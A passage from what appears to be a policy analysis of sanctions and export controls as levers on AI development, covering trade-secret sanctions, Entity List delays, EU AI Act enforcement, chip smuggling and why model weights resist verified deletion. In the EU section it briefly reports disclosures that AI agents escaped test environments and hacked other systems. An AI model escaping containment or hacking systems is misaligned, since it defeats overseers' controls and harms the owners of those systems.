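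On 30 December 2025 the Treasury removed three people from its sanctions list, saying they had taken steps to separate themselves from Intellexa. Dilian and the main companies remained under sanctions at the start of 2026. An individual can satisfy the test of changed circumstances by resigning, while the company carries on with other staff. Removing people who have really left may still weaken a sanctioned company by giving its employees a reason to leave. Anyone using this approach against an AI developer would need to know whether departing engineers had taken code or model weights with them.

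### Sanctions over Google's AI secrets

On 19 October 2026 the State Department imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities connected to Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. While at Google, Ding had copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material about the chips and systems the company uses for AI. One of the five entities was Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which Ding founded and which developed software for training AI models. The other four were MiraclePlus, a venture capital firm that runs a programme for start-ups, and three of its affiliates.

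The government used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law in January 2023. The act covers foreign parties that have knowingly engaged in, or benefited from, significant theft of Americans' trade secrets since then. It also covers those that gave the theft significant support. The theft must have contributed, or be reasonably likely to contribute, to a significant threat to US security, foreign policy or the economy. The act had been used only once before, in February 2026, against a Russian businessman and two companies, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026).

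This test is easier for the government to meet than the criminal one. In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding of trade-secret theft and economic espionage, but in August the judge threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence that he meant to benefit the Chinese government. He received a 12-month sentence, and the Justice Department is appealing the espionage ruling, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The sanctions act doesn't require intent to help a foreign government, so the ruling did not prevent the State Department from imposing sanctions.

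The State Department said that MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed capital in exchange for a stake, and treated this as significant support for the theft of Google's trade secrets. It did not have to show that MiraclePlus had handled Google's files. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026), the sanctions freeze any assets the five entities hold within US jurisdiction, restrict their banking and bar Americans from making significant investments in them. A Treasury licence lets others wind down their dealings with MiraclePlus and its affiliates until 19 January 2027, but it doesn't cover Zhisuan. The licence limits the damage to business partners and requires nothing of MiraclePlus, so it isn't relief in return for compliance.

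MiraclePlus denied that it had ever invested in Zhisuan and said it had received no warning. It is seeking removal through "candid communication", according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. Its denial fits OFAC's first ground for removal, that the listing had no basis, and OFAC's portal also accepts petitions from parties listed by the State Department. To succeed on that ground, MiraclePlus would need evidence from before the sanctions, such as investment records. If it did invest, it would have to rely on changed circumstances, and it is less clear what change would be enough, because selling its stake wouldn't undo support it had already given.

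A week after the sanctions, China's commerce ministry published draft rules against foreign companies that infringe Chinese trade secrets in ways that endanger national interests. The ministry could bar a company from trading with China, investing there or sending staff there. Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026) explains that the ministry could ease or lift the restrictions if the company took corrective steps, such as ending the infringement or compensating the victim. Chinese businesses with a genuine need to deal with the company could seek exemptions.

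The Chinese draft is more specific than the American system about what a company can do to earn relief. OFAC's guide lists examples of changed circumstances, such as stopping the conduct, resigning and dissolving the company, but it doesn't mention compensating the victim. The ministry would still have wide discretion, because the draft would allow it to grant relief but not require it to. The ministry could also act against a threat before any harm occurred. Steptoe notes that the American trade-secrets act doesn't allow this, though the Entity List already covers companies that merely pose a significant risk. Public comment on the draft closed on 24 November 2026.

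### The listings that never appeared

In June 2026 Reuters reported that the US government had held back the listing of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, and more than 100 other companies (*US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms*, The Straits Times, 2026). The committee had approved them for the Entity List in 2025, but the Commerce Department had not published their names. At least 75 of the companies awaiting listing were Chinese businesses working on advanced chips, chipmaking equipment or AI models.

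A senior State Department official said in 2025 that DeepSeek supported China's military and intelligence operations and had tried to use shell companies in South-East Asia to obtain restricted chips. Unnamed sources told Reuters that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of BIS, had avoided listing Chinese companies since late 2025 for fear of raising tensions with Beijing. BIS did not directly answer questions about the delay. The sources' account is consistent with the public record, which shows that Commerce added no names to the list between October 2025 and November 2026.

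The committee's rules made this possible because they set no deadline for BIS to publish a listing once a final decision has cleared it. Until BIS publishes the listing, the company faces no new licence requirement, and its American suppliers may not know there is a problem.

A penalty that depends on diplomacy deters less. In the earlier numerical example, the target valued the capability at 30 and complied because this was below the limit of 36. If the sender acted on only half of its inspectors' reports of breaches, whether they were true or false, the limit would fall to 18 and the target would cheat, even though the inspections were just as good.

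Washington may still have had good reason to wait. China controls most of the world's supply of refined rare earths, which American manufacturers need, and had agreed to suspend new limits on exporting them. In return, the United States suspended a rule that would have extended the Entity List to many subsidiaries of listed companies. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) notes that BIS can bring the rule back without further notice. This relief is also conditional, but the Chinese government has to meet the condition, and the subsidiaries don't have to change anything. Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026), from Chinese state media, quoted experts who called the delay in new listings a positive signal for relations.

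The pause ended on 23 November 2026, when Commerce listed Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company suspected of diverting AI chips to China, along with companies linked to it. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that US authorities had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, and that the listing followed criticism from lawmakers and the Treasury secretary. Political pressure can therefore speed up a listing as well as delay one.

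### Access to the European market

The US government can't put American companies on the Entity List, but it can restrict them in other ways, such as the export order it issued on Anthropic's models in June 2026. The European Union can also act against American developers, because its AI Act applies to companies that offer AI models in the EU, wherever they are based. The European Commission has had the power to enforce the act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

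The strictest of these rules apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning their abilities could cause serious, large-scale harm. The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The 100-billion-weight model in the earlier example, at about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, would fall below this threshold. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

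The Commission can escalate in steps. It can demand documents, then evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. If it finds a serious risk, it can hold talks with the developer, which may offer to fix the problem. The Commission can make that offer legally binding and close the matter. It can also require the developer to restrict the model in the EU or withdraw it.

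Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million, so one with a turnover of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million. A fine isn't lifted when the company complies, so the restriction on sales is closer to a conditional sanction. A developer can try to avoid the restriction by making binding commitments. The act doesn't specify what a developer must show to have a restriction lifted, which leaves relief largely to the Commission's judgement.

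The first major test may come soon. Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models.

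Some lawyers argue that the act doesn't cover these incidents, because it exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. The Commission could reply that the exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, although an accidental escape may not count as such testing. If the lawyers are right, a developer could build a dangerous system for its own use and remain outside the act as long as it kept the system off the market. Even a broader law would have limited leverage there, because a ban on sales does little to a company that never intended to sell the system.

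## Chips and computing power as the thing withheld

Even a developer that never sells its system needs computing power. Withholding advanced chips is therefore a government's strongest means of influencing AI development in another country. The United States has restricted exports of these chips to China since October 2022.

Advanced AI chips are easier to withhold than training text, research papers or engineers, which cross borders more freely. Only a few companies can design or make the chips, and officials can count them because they are physical goods with serial numbers. Developers also have to keep buying newer chips, which do the same work faster and with less power, to avoid falling behind.

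| Link in the chain | Main suppliers | Who can cut it |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking tools | ASML (Netherlands), Tokyo Electron (Japan), Applied Materials (United States) | The Dutch, Japanese and US governments |
| Chip design | Nvidia and AMD (United States) | The US government |
| Manufacture | TSMC (Taiwan); SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea) for memory | Their own governments, and the United States through its rules on foreign-made chips |
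| Servers | Super Micro (United States), Gigabyte (Taiwan) | Their own governments, and Nvidia, which can refuse to approve a sale |
| Data centres | Operators in Malaysia, Singapore and many other countries | The host government, lenders, and the United States through chip licences |
| Rented computing | Cloud companies | The cloud company, the host government and, since November 2026, the United States |

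The United States can act at nearly every link in the supply chain because its export rules cover American technology abroad. An Nvidia chip made in Taiwan needs an American licence wherever the rules restrict it, even if it never enters the United States. How quickly a restriction takes effect depends on the link. Withholding chipmaking tools limits the chips China can make years from now, whereas cutting off rented computing can stop a training run the same day.

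### Licensed sales of the H200

Until January 2026, American officials by default refused licences to send advanced AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that default with case-by-case review for chips up to a set performance level, including Nvidia's H200.

The limit is a total processing performance (TPP) of 21,000. TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 990 × 16, or 15,800, which is below the limit. Nvidia's newer B200, from its Blackwell generation, has a TPP of about 36,000, so license applications for it still face a presumption of denial.

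An exporter must certify that the sale will not make American customers wait longer, and that its shipments of the chip to China will not exceed half of its shipments to American users. An independent American laboratory must test a sample of the chips. The buyer must screen anyone who will use them remotely, and the ordinary bans on military use still apply. President Trump also required a 25% payment to the US government.

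None of these conditions concerns how dangerous the buyer's AI systems are. A Chinese developer that agreed to stop work on a forbidden capability would not earn more chips under this rule. The conditions mainly protect American supply and keep the chips from particular users.

Beijing also limited the trade. It initially refused to let Chinese companies buy the chips, and the first shipments took more than eight months to arrive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips*. The United States has approved about two dozen firms, including ZTE, which it nearly put out of business in 2018. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent alone had approval for more than 400,000 H200s, according to a Reuters report cited in Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities*. Yet in the quarter that ended in July, H200 sales to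 customers in China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue.

That last figure comes from a New York Times investigation, printed in The Business Times as *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026), which also looked at who had received the licences. Reporters visited the listed address of New Matrix, a company approved to assemble H200s into servers, and found it empty, with wires hanging from the ceiling. New Matrix's owners have ties to Wise Road, a private equity firm on the Entity List. A second approved assembler, Maginfra, had a small locked room with a few desks. Analysts believed the company was an offshoot of the blacklisted server maker Inspur.

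An empty office doesn't prove that anyone diverted chips, and both companies were intermediaries rather than final users. But the licence depends on who the buyer is and whom it gives access. If the Commerce Department cannot establish both before a sale, it has little chance of enforcing the conditions afterwards.

### The November rule on overseas data centres

For years, Chinese companies could rent chips abroad that they could not import. In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that they needed licences to supply advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever those companies operated. But under the same guidance, genuine data-centre operators did not have to stop using chips they already had.

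A rule in force since 19 November 2026 closes much of this gap. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which is unusual for an export rule. It followed revelations about ties between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former executive of the cloud company Megaspeed.

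Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) sets out the rule's main terms. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows, or has reason to know, that the centre gives companies from China or other countries under American arms embargoes access to more than 12 million TPP in total. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule by spreading a cluster over several buildings. If a data centre won't say who its customers are, the rule presumes that the supplier knows who they are. Computing used only for systems that recommend products or content is exempt.

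Twelve million TPP is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which match the H200 in processing speed. At 40% of their peak speed, a plausible rate for a large training run, they perform about 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second. Training the model with 100 billion weights in the earlier example takes about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, or more than seven months at that rate. Data centres below the threshold can therefore run models and train small ones, but training a leading model would be very slow. An S&P analyst quoted in Toyo Keizai's *中国依存"が裏目に出た東南アジアのAIデータセンター* put the threshold at about one megawatt of contracted power, low enough to cover most data centres.

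The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. The Commerce Department considers these countries more likely than most to let chips through to China.

Operators that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. Guidance issued on 1 December confirmed that some of them need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue and that officials will decide case by case, VOA reported. The rule does not settle what happens to an operator that applies in time but has no answer by then, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

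| Measure | Who needs permission | What would help to get it |
|---|---|---|
| H200 rule, January 2026 | Exporters selling to China | Enough supply in the United States, independent tests, a buyer that screens its users |
| Data-centre rule, November 2026 | Suppliers and operators that serve Chinese companies above the threshold | Unstated, because the rule gives no factors for the case-by-case review |
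| Five-country rule, November 2026 | Suppliers to those countries | Effective local export controls and cooperation with American enforcement |

Only the five-country rule resembles a conditional sanction. It specifies what kind of conduct by governments would improve their companies' chances of a licence, and the Commerce Department has said that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or a lower export status. The United Arab Emirates has better terms, since American officials presume that they will approve its applications. But the conduct that counts is policing chips, so Malaysia could earn licences by catching smugglers, while nothing a Chinese developer does about the safety of its models would help.

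The rule simply denies Chinese developers access to American chips. According to the rule's text, quoted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), the restrictions "will undermine the ability" of companies in countries of concern to train advanced models on American chips. An operator can avoid the licence requirement by dropping Chinese customers, but those customers have no equivalent way to avoid it, because the rule's test is where they are headquartered.

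The Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department direct power over remote access to controlled chips. The House of Representatives passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, but it had not become law by early December. In *Forget tariffs. New US chip rules are the bigger concern*, the Singapore researcher Chen expects Congress to pass this and other strict bills. One, the MATCH Act, would press allies to match American controls on chipmaking tools by threatening to impose US controls on their companies. Another would let Congress block chip exports, which would make it harder for a president to promise export licences as sanctions relief.

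### Delays at Chinese developers and their landlords

The best evidence of an effect on AI development is a late November Reuters report, carried in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, missed its planned release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month. One source said the new computing restrictions could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot, which rents most of its training capacity and prefers overseas providers, expects the gap between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access completely. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might then arrive around mid-2027.

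These are forecasts from unnamed people, made when the rule was a week old. The rule can't explain why GLM-5.5 was already late, which the sources attributed partly to American companies' growing success in blocking distillation. Anthropic had reported nearly 200 million suspicious exchanges with its models, which it linked to Chinese developers including Z.AI and Moonshot. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told VOA that blocking distillation slows the refinement of existing models, while limits on computing slow the long initial training of new ones. If he is right, most of the rule's effect will show up only in 2027.

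Developers can reduce the effect of losing access to computing power. Z.AI released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, and said a new design let it match models three or four times its size. Moonshot was looking for computing power in Europe and planned to approach Chinese chipmakers.

The rule affected the data-centre business faster. Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia, and Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four South-East Asian countries, according to news reports cited by Reuters. The Business Times' *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* reports that lenders to Zankore, an Indonesian company with a loan facility of up to $3.1 billion, began asking whether its chips could legally enter the country. They also considered the risk that the United States might grant a licence and later withdraw it. European banks had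 the same worry about Iran after 2016. This worry could make chip licences less valuable as sanctions relief, because a data centre takes years to pay back its loans.

### Megaspeed and the chips that arrive anyway

Chinese companies have obtained restricted computing power mainly by smuggling chips into China or renting them in other countries. Renting was generally legal before the November rule. Megaspeed is accused of smuggling chips, and it openly rented them to Chinese companies outside China.

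Megaspeed began as the Singapore arm of a Chinese gaming company and became Nvidia's largest customer in South-East Asia within three years. NDTV's *Alice Huang's Ties With Gaming Tycoons And Crime Syndicates* summarises a Financial Times investigation, which used trade data to show that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary imported $4.6 billion of hardware between December 2024 and December 2025. When Indonesian police raided another Megaspeed subsidiary in 2026, they found rows of server racks with the chips removed. Mint's *Alice Huang used her relationship with Jensen Huang* reports an estimate by The Information, a technology news site, that the network around the company had moved at least 240,000 Nvidia chips worth about $7.5 billion to China since 2023.

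Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and points to inspections by American and Malaysian officials, according to Protos' *How Alice Huang helped Nvidia with Chinese export restrictions*. Import records do not show where the chips went next. Some of the chips stayed in South-East Asia, where Alibaba and other Chinese companies rented them.

A New York Times investigation found firmer evidence, though for far fewer chips. Its reporters matched serial numbers in Chinese regulatory filings with manufacturers' records and traced nearly 400 Nvidia servers to Chinese companies connected to Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive. DNA India's *Nvidia Chip Scandal* notes that 28 of them held Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from China entirely. A typical server holds eight chips, so the traced machines contain roughly 3,200, or a little over 1% of The Information's estimate. The filings prove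 that restricted chips reached China, but the total is still very uncertain.

Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal block list in June 2025, but more than $800 million of Nvidia hardware still reached Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary between October 2025 and February 2026, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia hardware worth $800 million reached a firm*. About three dozen of Nvidia's 42,000 employees work on trade compliance. Nvidia says it has never knowingly supplied customers likely to divert chips, and it plans to require overseas buyers to run software that tracks the chips' location.

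Suppliers in the United States are another route. Inspur went on the Entity List in 2023, but its Californian subsidiary renamed itself Aivres and kept buying chips. Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion worth of chips to South-East Asia between April 2024 and February 2026, some of them to Megaspeed, according to a CBS News report described in Tom's Hardware's *Two Californian Nvidia AI chip customers are really Chinese-owned*.

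The Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List but left out a designation that would have covered a wider range of foreign-made goods. Megaspeed may therefore still be able to buy weaker chips and networking equipment, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*. Malaysia's response may matter more, because its trade ministry said it would advise every data-centre operator in the country to refuse the seven companies space and services, which could shut down chips that Megaspeed already has.

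Smuggling on this scale weakens efforts to withhold chips but does not defeat them. The Financial Times' sources said that smuggled processors sold in China for several times their retail price, which buyers would not pay if they could get enough chips elsewhere. Smugglers also have trouble supplying thousands of identical chips in one place with the manufacturer's support, which is what a developer most needs for a large training run.

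### Do chip controls use up their own leverage?

Critics argue that the controls push China to build its own chip industry, which will make the controls useless. Chan expects the gap between Chinese and leading American models to widen in the near term, but thinks the shift to domestic chips could make China less vulnerable later. Z.AI and DeepSeek already work with Huawei on systems built around its Ascend processors.

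Chinese chip output is still limited. Huawei planned in late 2025 to make about 600,000 of its Ascend 910C chips during 2026, according to Bloomberg. Each has about four-fifths of the rated speed of an H100, so the planned output is equivalent to about 480,000 H100s, twice the number of chips that Megaspeed's network allegedly moved in three years. But rated speed overstates how useful these chips are for long training runs, which also depend on memory, software and reliability. A source familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the computing capacity available in China could not replace what the company rents abroad. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that China still struggles to supply enough computing for training, and called 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether domestic systems can sustain it.

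US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He has an interest in saying so, but he also described a "paucity of orders" for the H200, which complicates the critics' argument. Beijing held back purchases of American chips even when Washington allowed them, partly to promote Chinese ones. China would therefore probably pursue self-sufficiency even without the controls, although they give its companies a stronger reason to cooperate.

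Substitution still matters a great deal for coercion. If domestic chips cut the cost of the sanctions from 100 to 80 in the earlier numerical example, the highest value a target can place on the capability and still comply falls from 36 to about 29, so the target that values it at 30 starts to cheat. A sender that wants to trade chips for restraint therefore has more leverage early on, while one that only wants delay can accept losing leverage if it uses the time gained.

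A further objection is that chips cannot be recalled once delivered, which is largely true inside China but less true elsewhere, because the November rule also covers changes in use. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an operator outside China that bought its chips for other customers needs a licence if it later gives Chinese companies access above the threshold, even if it took no part in the original export. Delivered chips also lose value as faster ones appear, so a stock built up in 2026 would give less of an advantage in 2029.

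A shipment of H200 chips is permanent relief, because the buyer keeps them even if it breaks a promise a month later. Rented computing is closer to a waiver, since the provider can switch it off. A sender that wanted to reward restraint would therefore do better to offer access to supervised data centres abroad than to ship chips. American policy in December 2026 is nearly the opposite. It allows H200 sales to China under licence but restricts rented access, which would be easier to withdraw. Even rented access is not fully reversible, because the customer can keep the weights of any model it has finished training.

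### What China can withhold

The rare earths that China refines are used in magnets for electric motors, missiles and many industrial machines. In April 2025 China began to require export licences for seven of these metals, and within weeks some carmakers outside the country had to pause production. After the United States issued its subsidiaries rule that September, China responded in October with much wider controls, which would have covered some foreign-made goods containing very small amounts of Chinese rare earths. This copied the American method of restricting foreign-made products that use American technology.

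Both governments then suspended these autumn measures. The United States first suspended its measures until 9 November 2026, according to the Federal Register (2025), and later extended the suspension until 10 January 2027. Each side can quickly restore what it suspended, so the arrangement resembles a mutual snapback. It has kept some restrictions on both sides out of force for more than a year without inspectors or a treaty.

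China has also begun to treat AI models as something to withhold. Its Announcement No. 48, of October 2026, proposes limits on exporting frontier model weights, and a registration requirement already applies. Foreign companies that build products on Chinese open-weight models could lose access to future versions, though not to copies they have already downloaded. By contrast, Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the November rule removed an American export control on model weights. The Biden administration had introduced that control in January 2025 as part of a wider set of rules, which the Trump administration had already declined to enforce.

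Rare earths currently give China more leverage than access to its AI models does. New mines and refineries take years to build, and factories stop when they run out of rare-earth magnets. A company that loses access to a Chinese model can usually switch to another, though it may be worse or more expensive. But as with chips, each time China withholds rare earths, it gives customers a reason to find other suppliers.

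### Threats between countries that can hurt each other

A target will believe a threat only if it expects the sender to prefer carrying it out to backing down. If the United States would gain 40 from withholding chips and lose 20 from Chinese retaliation, its threat is believable. If the United States would lose 50 from retaliation, China can expect it to back down, however much losing the chips would hurt China. The sender's vulnerability to retaliation therefore matters as much as the target's vulnerability to losing chips, and the largest threats may be the least believable because they invite the most retaliation.

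US policy in 2025 and 2026 partly fits this reasoning. Fear of raising tensions with Beijing apparently contributed to the long pause in Entity List additions. But the government announced the data-centre rule in the week that Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, so mutual leverage evidently did not rule out a serious new restriction. The government may have been more willing to risk the rule because it applies first to operators in third countries, and because a domestic scandal had made doing nothing more politically damaging.

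Mutual leverage can also make promises more believable. In the simple model, the target doubts that relief will last because the sender loses nothing by taking it away. If the target can stop exporting rare earths in reply, the sender does lose something by breaking its promise. Iran had no such protection in 2018 and could respond only by expanding its nuclear programme. China is better protected, so an American offer of chips should be more credible to Beijing than sanctions relief was to Tehran.

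Neither government has yet used that leverage for AI safety. At Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions that involve AI. Bessent said the agreement had nothing to do with the two countries' competition over AI, and in the same interview he promised that the chip restrictions would stay in place. A bargain that linked AI limits to chip restrictions would have a better chance if both countries accepted the same limit, because each could then punish the other's breach without doing itself more harm than it was willing to accept. If only one side wanted the limit, the other could use its own leverage to refuse.

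## What changes when the banned capability is software

Unlike chips, trained models are files, while the inspection methods developed for uranium assume that the forbidden thing stays where inspectors last saw it.

### A uranium stockpile and a trained model

| Question | Enriched uranium | Trained model | Effect on a conditional sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can inspectors count it? | Yes, by weight and enrichment level | They can count the copies they find, but there is no total to check against | The sender can't define compliance as handing over a known amount |
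| Can the target move it unseen? | With difficulty, while seals and cameras are in place | Yes, on a portable drive or over the internet | A breach may leave no evidence |
| Can the target copy it? | No, it has to enrich every kilogram | Yes, perfectly and at almost no cost | Handing over one copy gives nothing up |
| Can the target give it up for good? | Yes, by down-blending it or shipping it abroad | Only by deleting every copy, which it can't prove | Relief for deletion rewards an unproven claim |
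| Can the target rebuild it? | Yes, with enrichment plants and time | Yes, with chips and time, and it needs less of both each year | A restored penalty has less time to work |

The biggest difference is that software can be copied. Iran no longer had the uranium it shipped to Russia in 2015, but a developer that hands over a model's weights may still have another copy.

Sanctions relief is therefore a weak incentive to delete a model. In the earlier model, a target prefers honest compliance to cheating only if it values the capability at less than r(d − f)C. Suppose a developer deletes a model in front of inspectors, who have a 15% chance of learning about a hidden copy, perhaps from an informer. With the other figures unchanged (r at 0.6, f at 0.1 and C at 100), the limit is 0.6 × (0.15 − 0.1) × 100 = 3, down from 36 when inspectors caught 70% of cheats. The sender would have to raise the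 cost of the sanctions tenfold just to make a developer that values the model at 30 indifferent between complying and cheating.

An honest developer suffers too, because it can't prove that no copy exists. Iraq had the same problem after it destroyed weapons without witnesses. Opponents of relief could always claim that the developer kept a copy, so the developer would have less reason to expect relief.

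Publishing the weights is worse for the sender. Nobody can recall the copies, so the target can no longer comply even if it wants to, and what Schelling called compellence is impossible. A penalty imposed after publication can still punish the developer and perhaps deter the next release.

The threat can backfire. A developer that expects sanctions to close its business may publish the weights of its best model first, so that its customers and home country keep the benefit. It could also threaten to publish them if sanctions are imposed. A sender therefore needs to make its demand before release and ensure that the developer is better off withholding the weights.

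### Where the contrast is overstated

Uranium can also be hard to track. Inspectors have been unable to account for Iran's most enriched uranium, a stock weighing less than half a tonne, since the attacks of June 2025.

Knowledge also survives nuclear disarmament. South Africa shredded its bomb designs but could not prove that no copy remained, and Iran kept an archive of its earlier weapons work. But a bomb-maker needs more than designs. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that much of the skill passes from person to person and can be lost once people stop practising it. Model weights remain usable in storage, and using them takes far less skill than making them did.

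Large models also need substantial hardware. Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights and takes up 1.56 terabytes, according to TechNews' *月之暗面公開 Kimi K3 模型權重，成本效益高衝擊美國閉源陣營* (2026). Downloading it over a gigabit connection would take about three and a half hours. Raymond (2026) estimated in *2.8兆パラメータAI「Kimi K3」公開 動かすには1億円超級サーバが必要?* that running it at a practical speed takes 12 to 16 H200 chips, in a system costing 100 to 200 million yen.

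That is too much for most individuals, but it is only about two standard servers. A company, a government agency or a well-funded criminal group could buy or rent them, and inspectors would be unlikely to notice. Serving millions of users or training a successor takes far more chips, so sanctions are more likely to limit those activities than possession.

A stored model also goes out of date. If a government wants AI mainly to stay ahead of a rival, a hidden copy from 2026 may be worth little to it by 2029. But the copy keeps its dangerous capabilities. If it could help a novice make a pathogen in 2026, it can still do so in 2029 unless defences have improved.

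### Why the line itself moves

A limit on training compute loosens over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. By contrast, Iran's 3.67% limit on uranium enrichment meant the same thing in 2025 as in 2015.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today will take about 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in two years. Moonshot says that K3's design gets about 2.5 times as much out of each unit of compute as Kimi K2, which came out a year earlier, according to Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*. That figure is a useful low estimate, though it covers one company's design changes and may leave out gains from better training data.

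| Years from now | Compute needed if efficiency improves 6-fold a year | Compute needed if it improves 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 6.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> |

The compute needed for the capability falls below the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP after about 15 months at the faster rate and two and a half years at the slower one. The hardware needed falls in proportion. At the speed assumed earlier, the 750 H100 chips that the November 2026 data-centre rule allows without a licence would need more than ten years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but only about three and a half months to perform 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup>.

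Figures from Anthropic, a leading developer, support this. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including some that advanced the frontier, so a cap at that level would have allowed them. Kaplan added that public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high, so outsiders could also wrongly accuse a developer of exceeding a cap. He still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, which suggests that limiting it would slow developers down even if no fixed amount of compute marks the point where models become dangerous.

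The hardware requirements for running a model can also fall. In December 2026 the Chinese developer MiniMax released M4, which it had designed for Chinese chips with little fast memory. Mediasat's *MiniMax Unveils M4 AI Model Built for Huawei Chips, Not Nvidia* (2026) reports that, by MiniMax's measurements, M4 on a Huawei chip produces three times the total output of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 on an Nvidia GB300, although the Huawei chip has 13% of the GB300's computing speed. The two chips ran different models, so the gain came from M4's design.

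A sender could lower its cap every year to keep pace with progress. But a target that has already complied may see this as a new demand and trust the promise of relief less. The two sides could avoid this by agreeing on a schedule in advance, but they would have to predict the rate of progress. After three annual sixfold cuts, the cap would be close to the compute OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020 and would catch many harmless projects.

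### Rules on compute, capability and conduct

A big advantage of a compute rule is that inspectors can in principle check compliance by measuring chips, electricity and time, without looking inside the model. Developers also know before they start training whether they will break the rule. This makes a conditional sanction's demand and its test for relief clear.

A rule that limits tested capability targets the danger directly, so it doesn't loosen as training becomes more efficient. But the tester needs access to the model, and the developer may learn only after training that the model exceeds the limit. Developers can also reach the limit sooner than the drafters expected. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on an index combining many benchmarks rose almost twice as fast over two years as it had over the previous two.

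Test scores also lack a constant unit. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that one more point on an AI benchmark has no constant meaning, whereas one more degree Celsius always means the same amount of extra heat. This matters less for a pass mark, which only requires scores to put models in the right order, than for penalties matched to the size of the breach or partial relief offered for a partial reduction in capability.

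A conduct rule forbids an act, such as selling a model to a foreign army, publishing weights before a safety test, or training on the outputs of another company's model without permission. The target can stop the act without destroying anything, which suits a conditional sanction. American chip licences already require cloud companies that receive H200s to commit not to transfer model weights trained on them, according to National Law Review. However, a developer can still build a dangerous model without doing anything these rules forbid.

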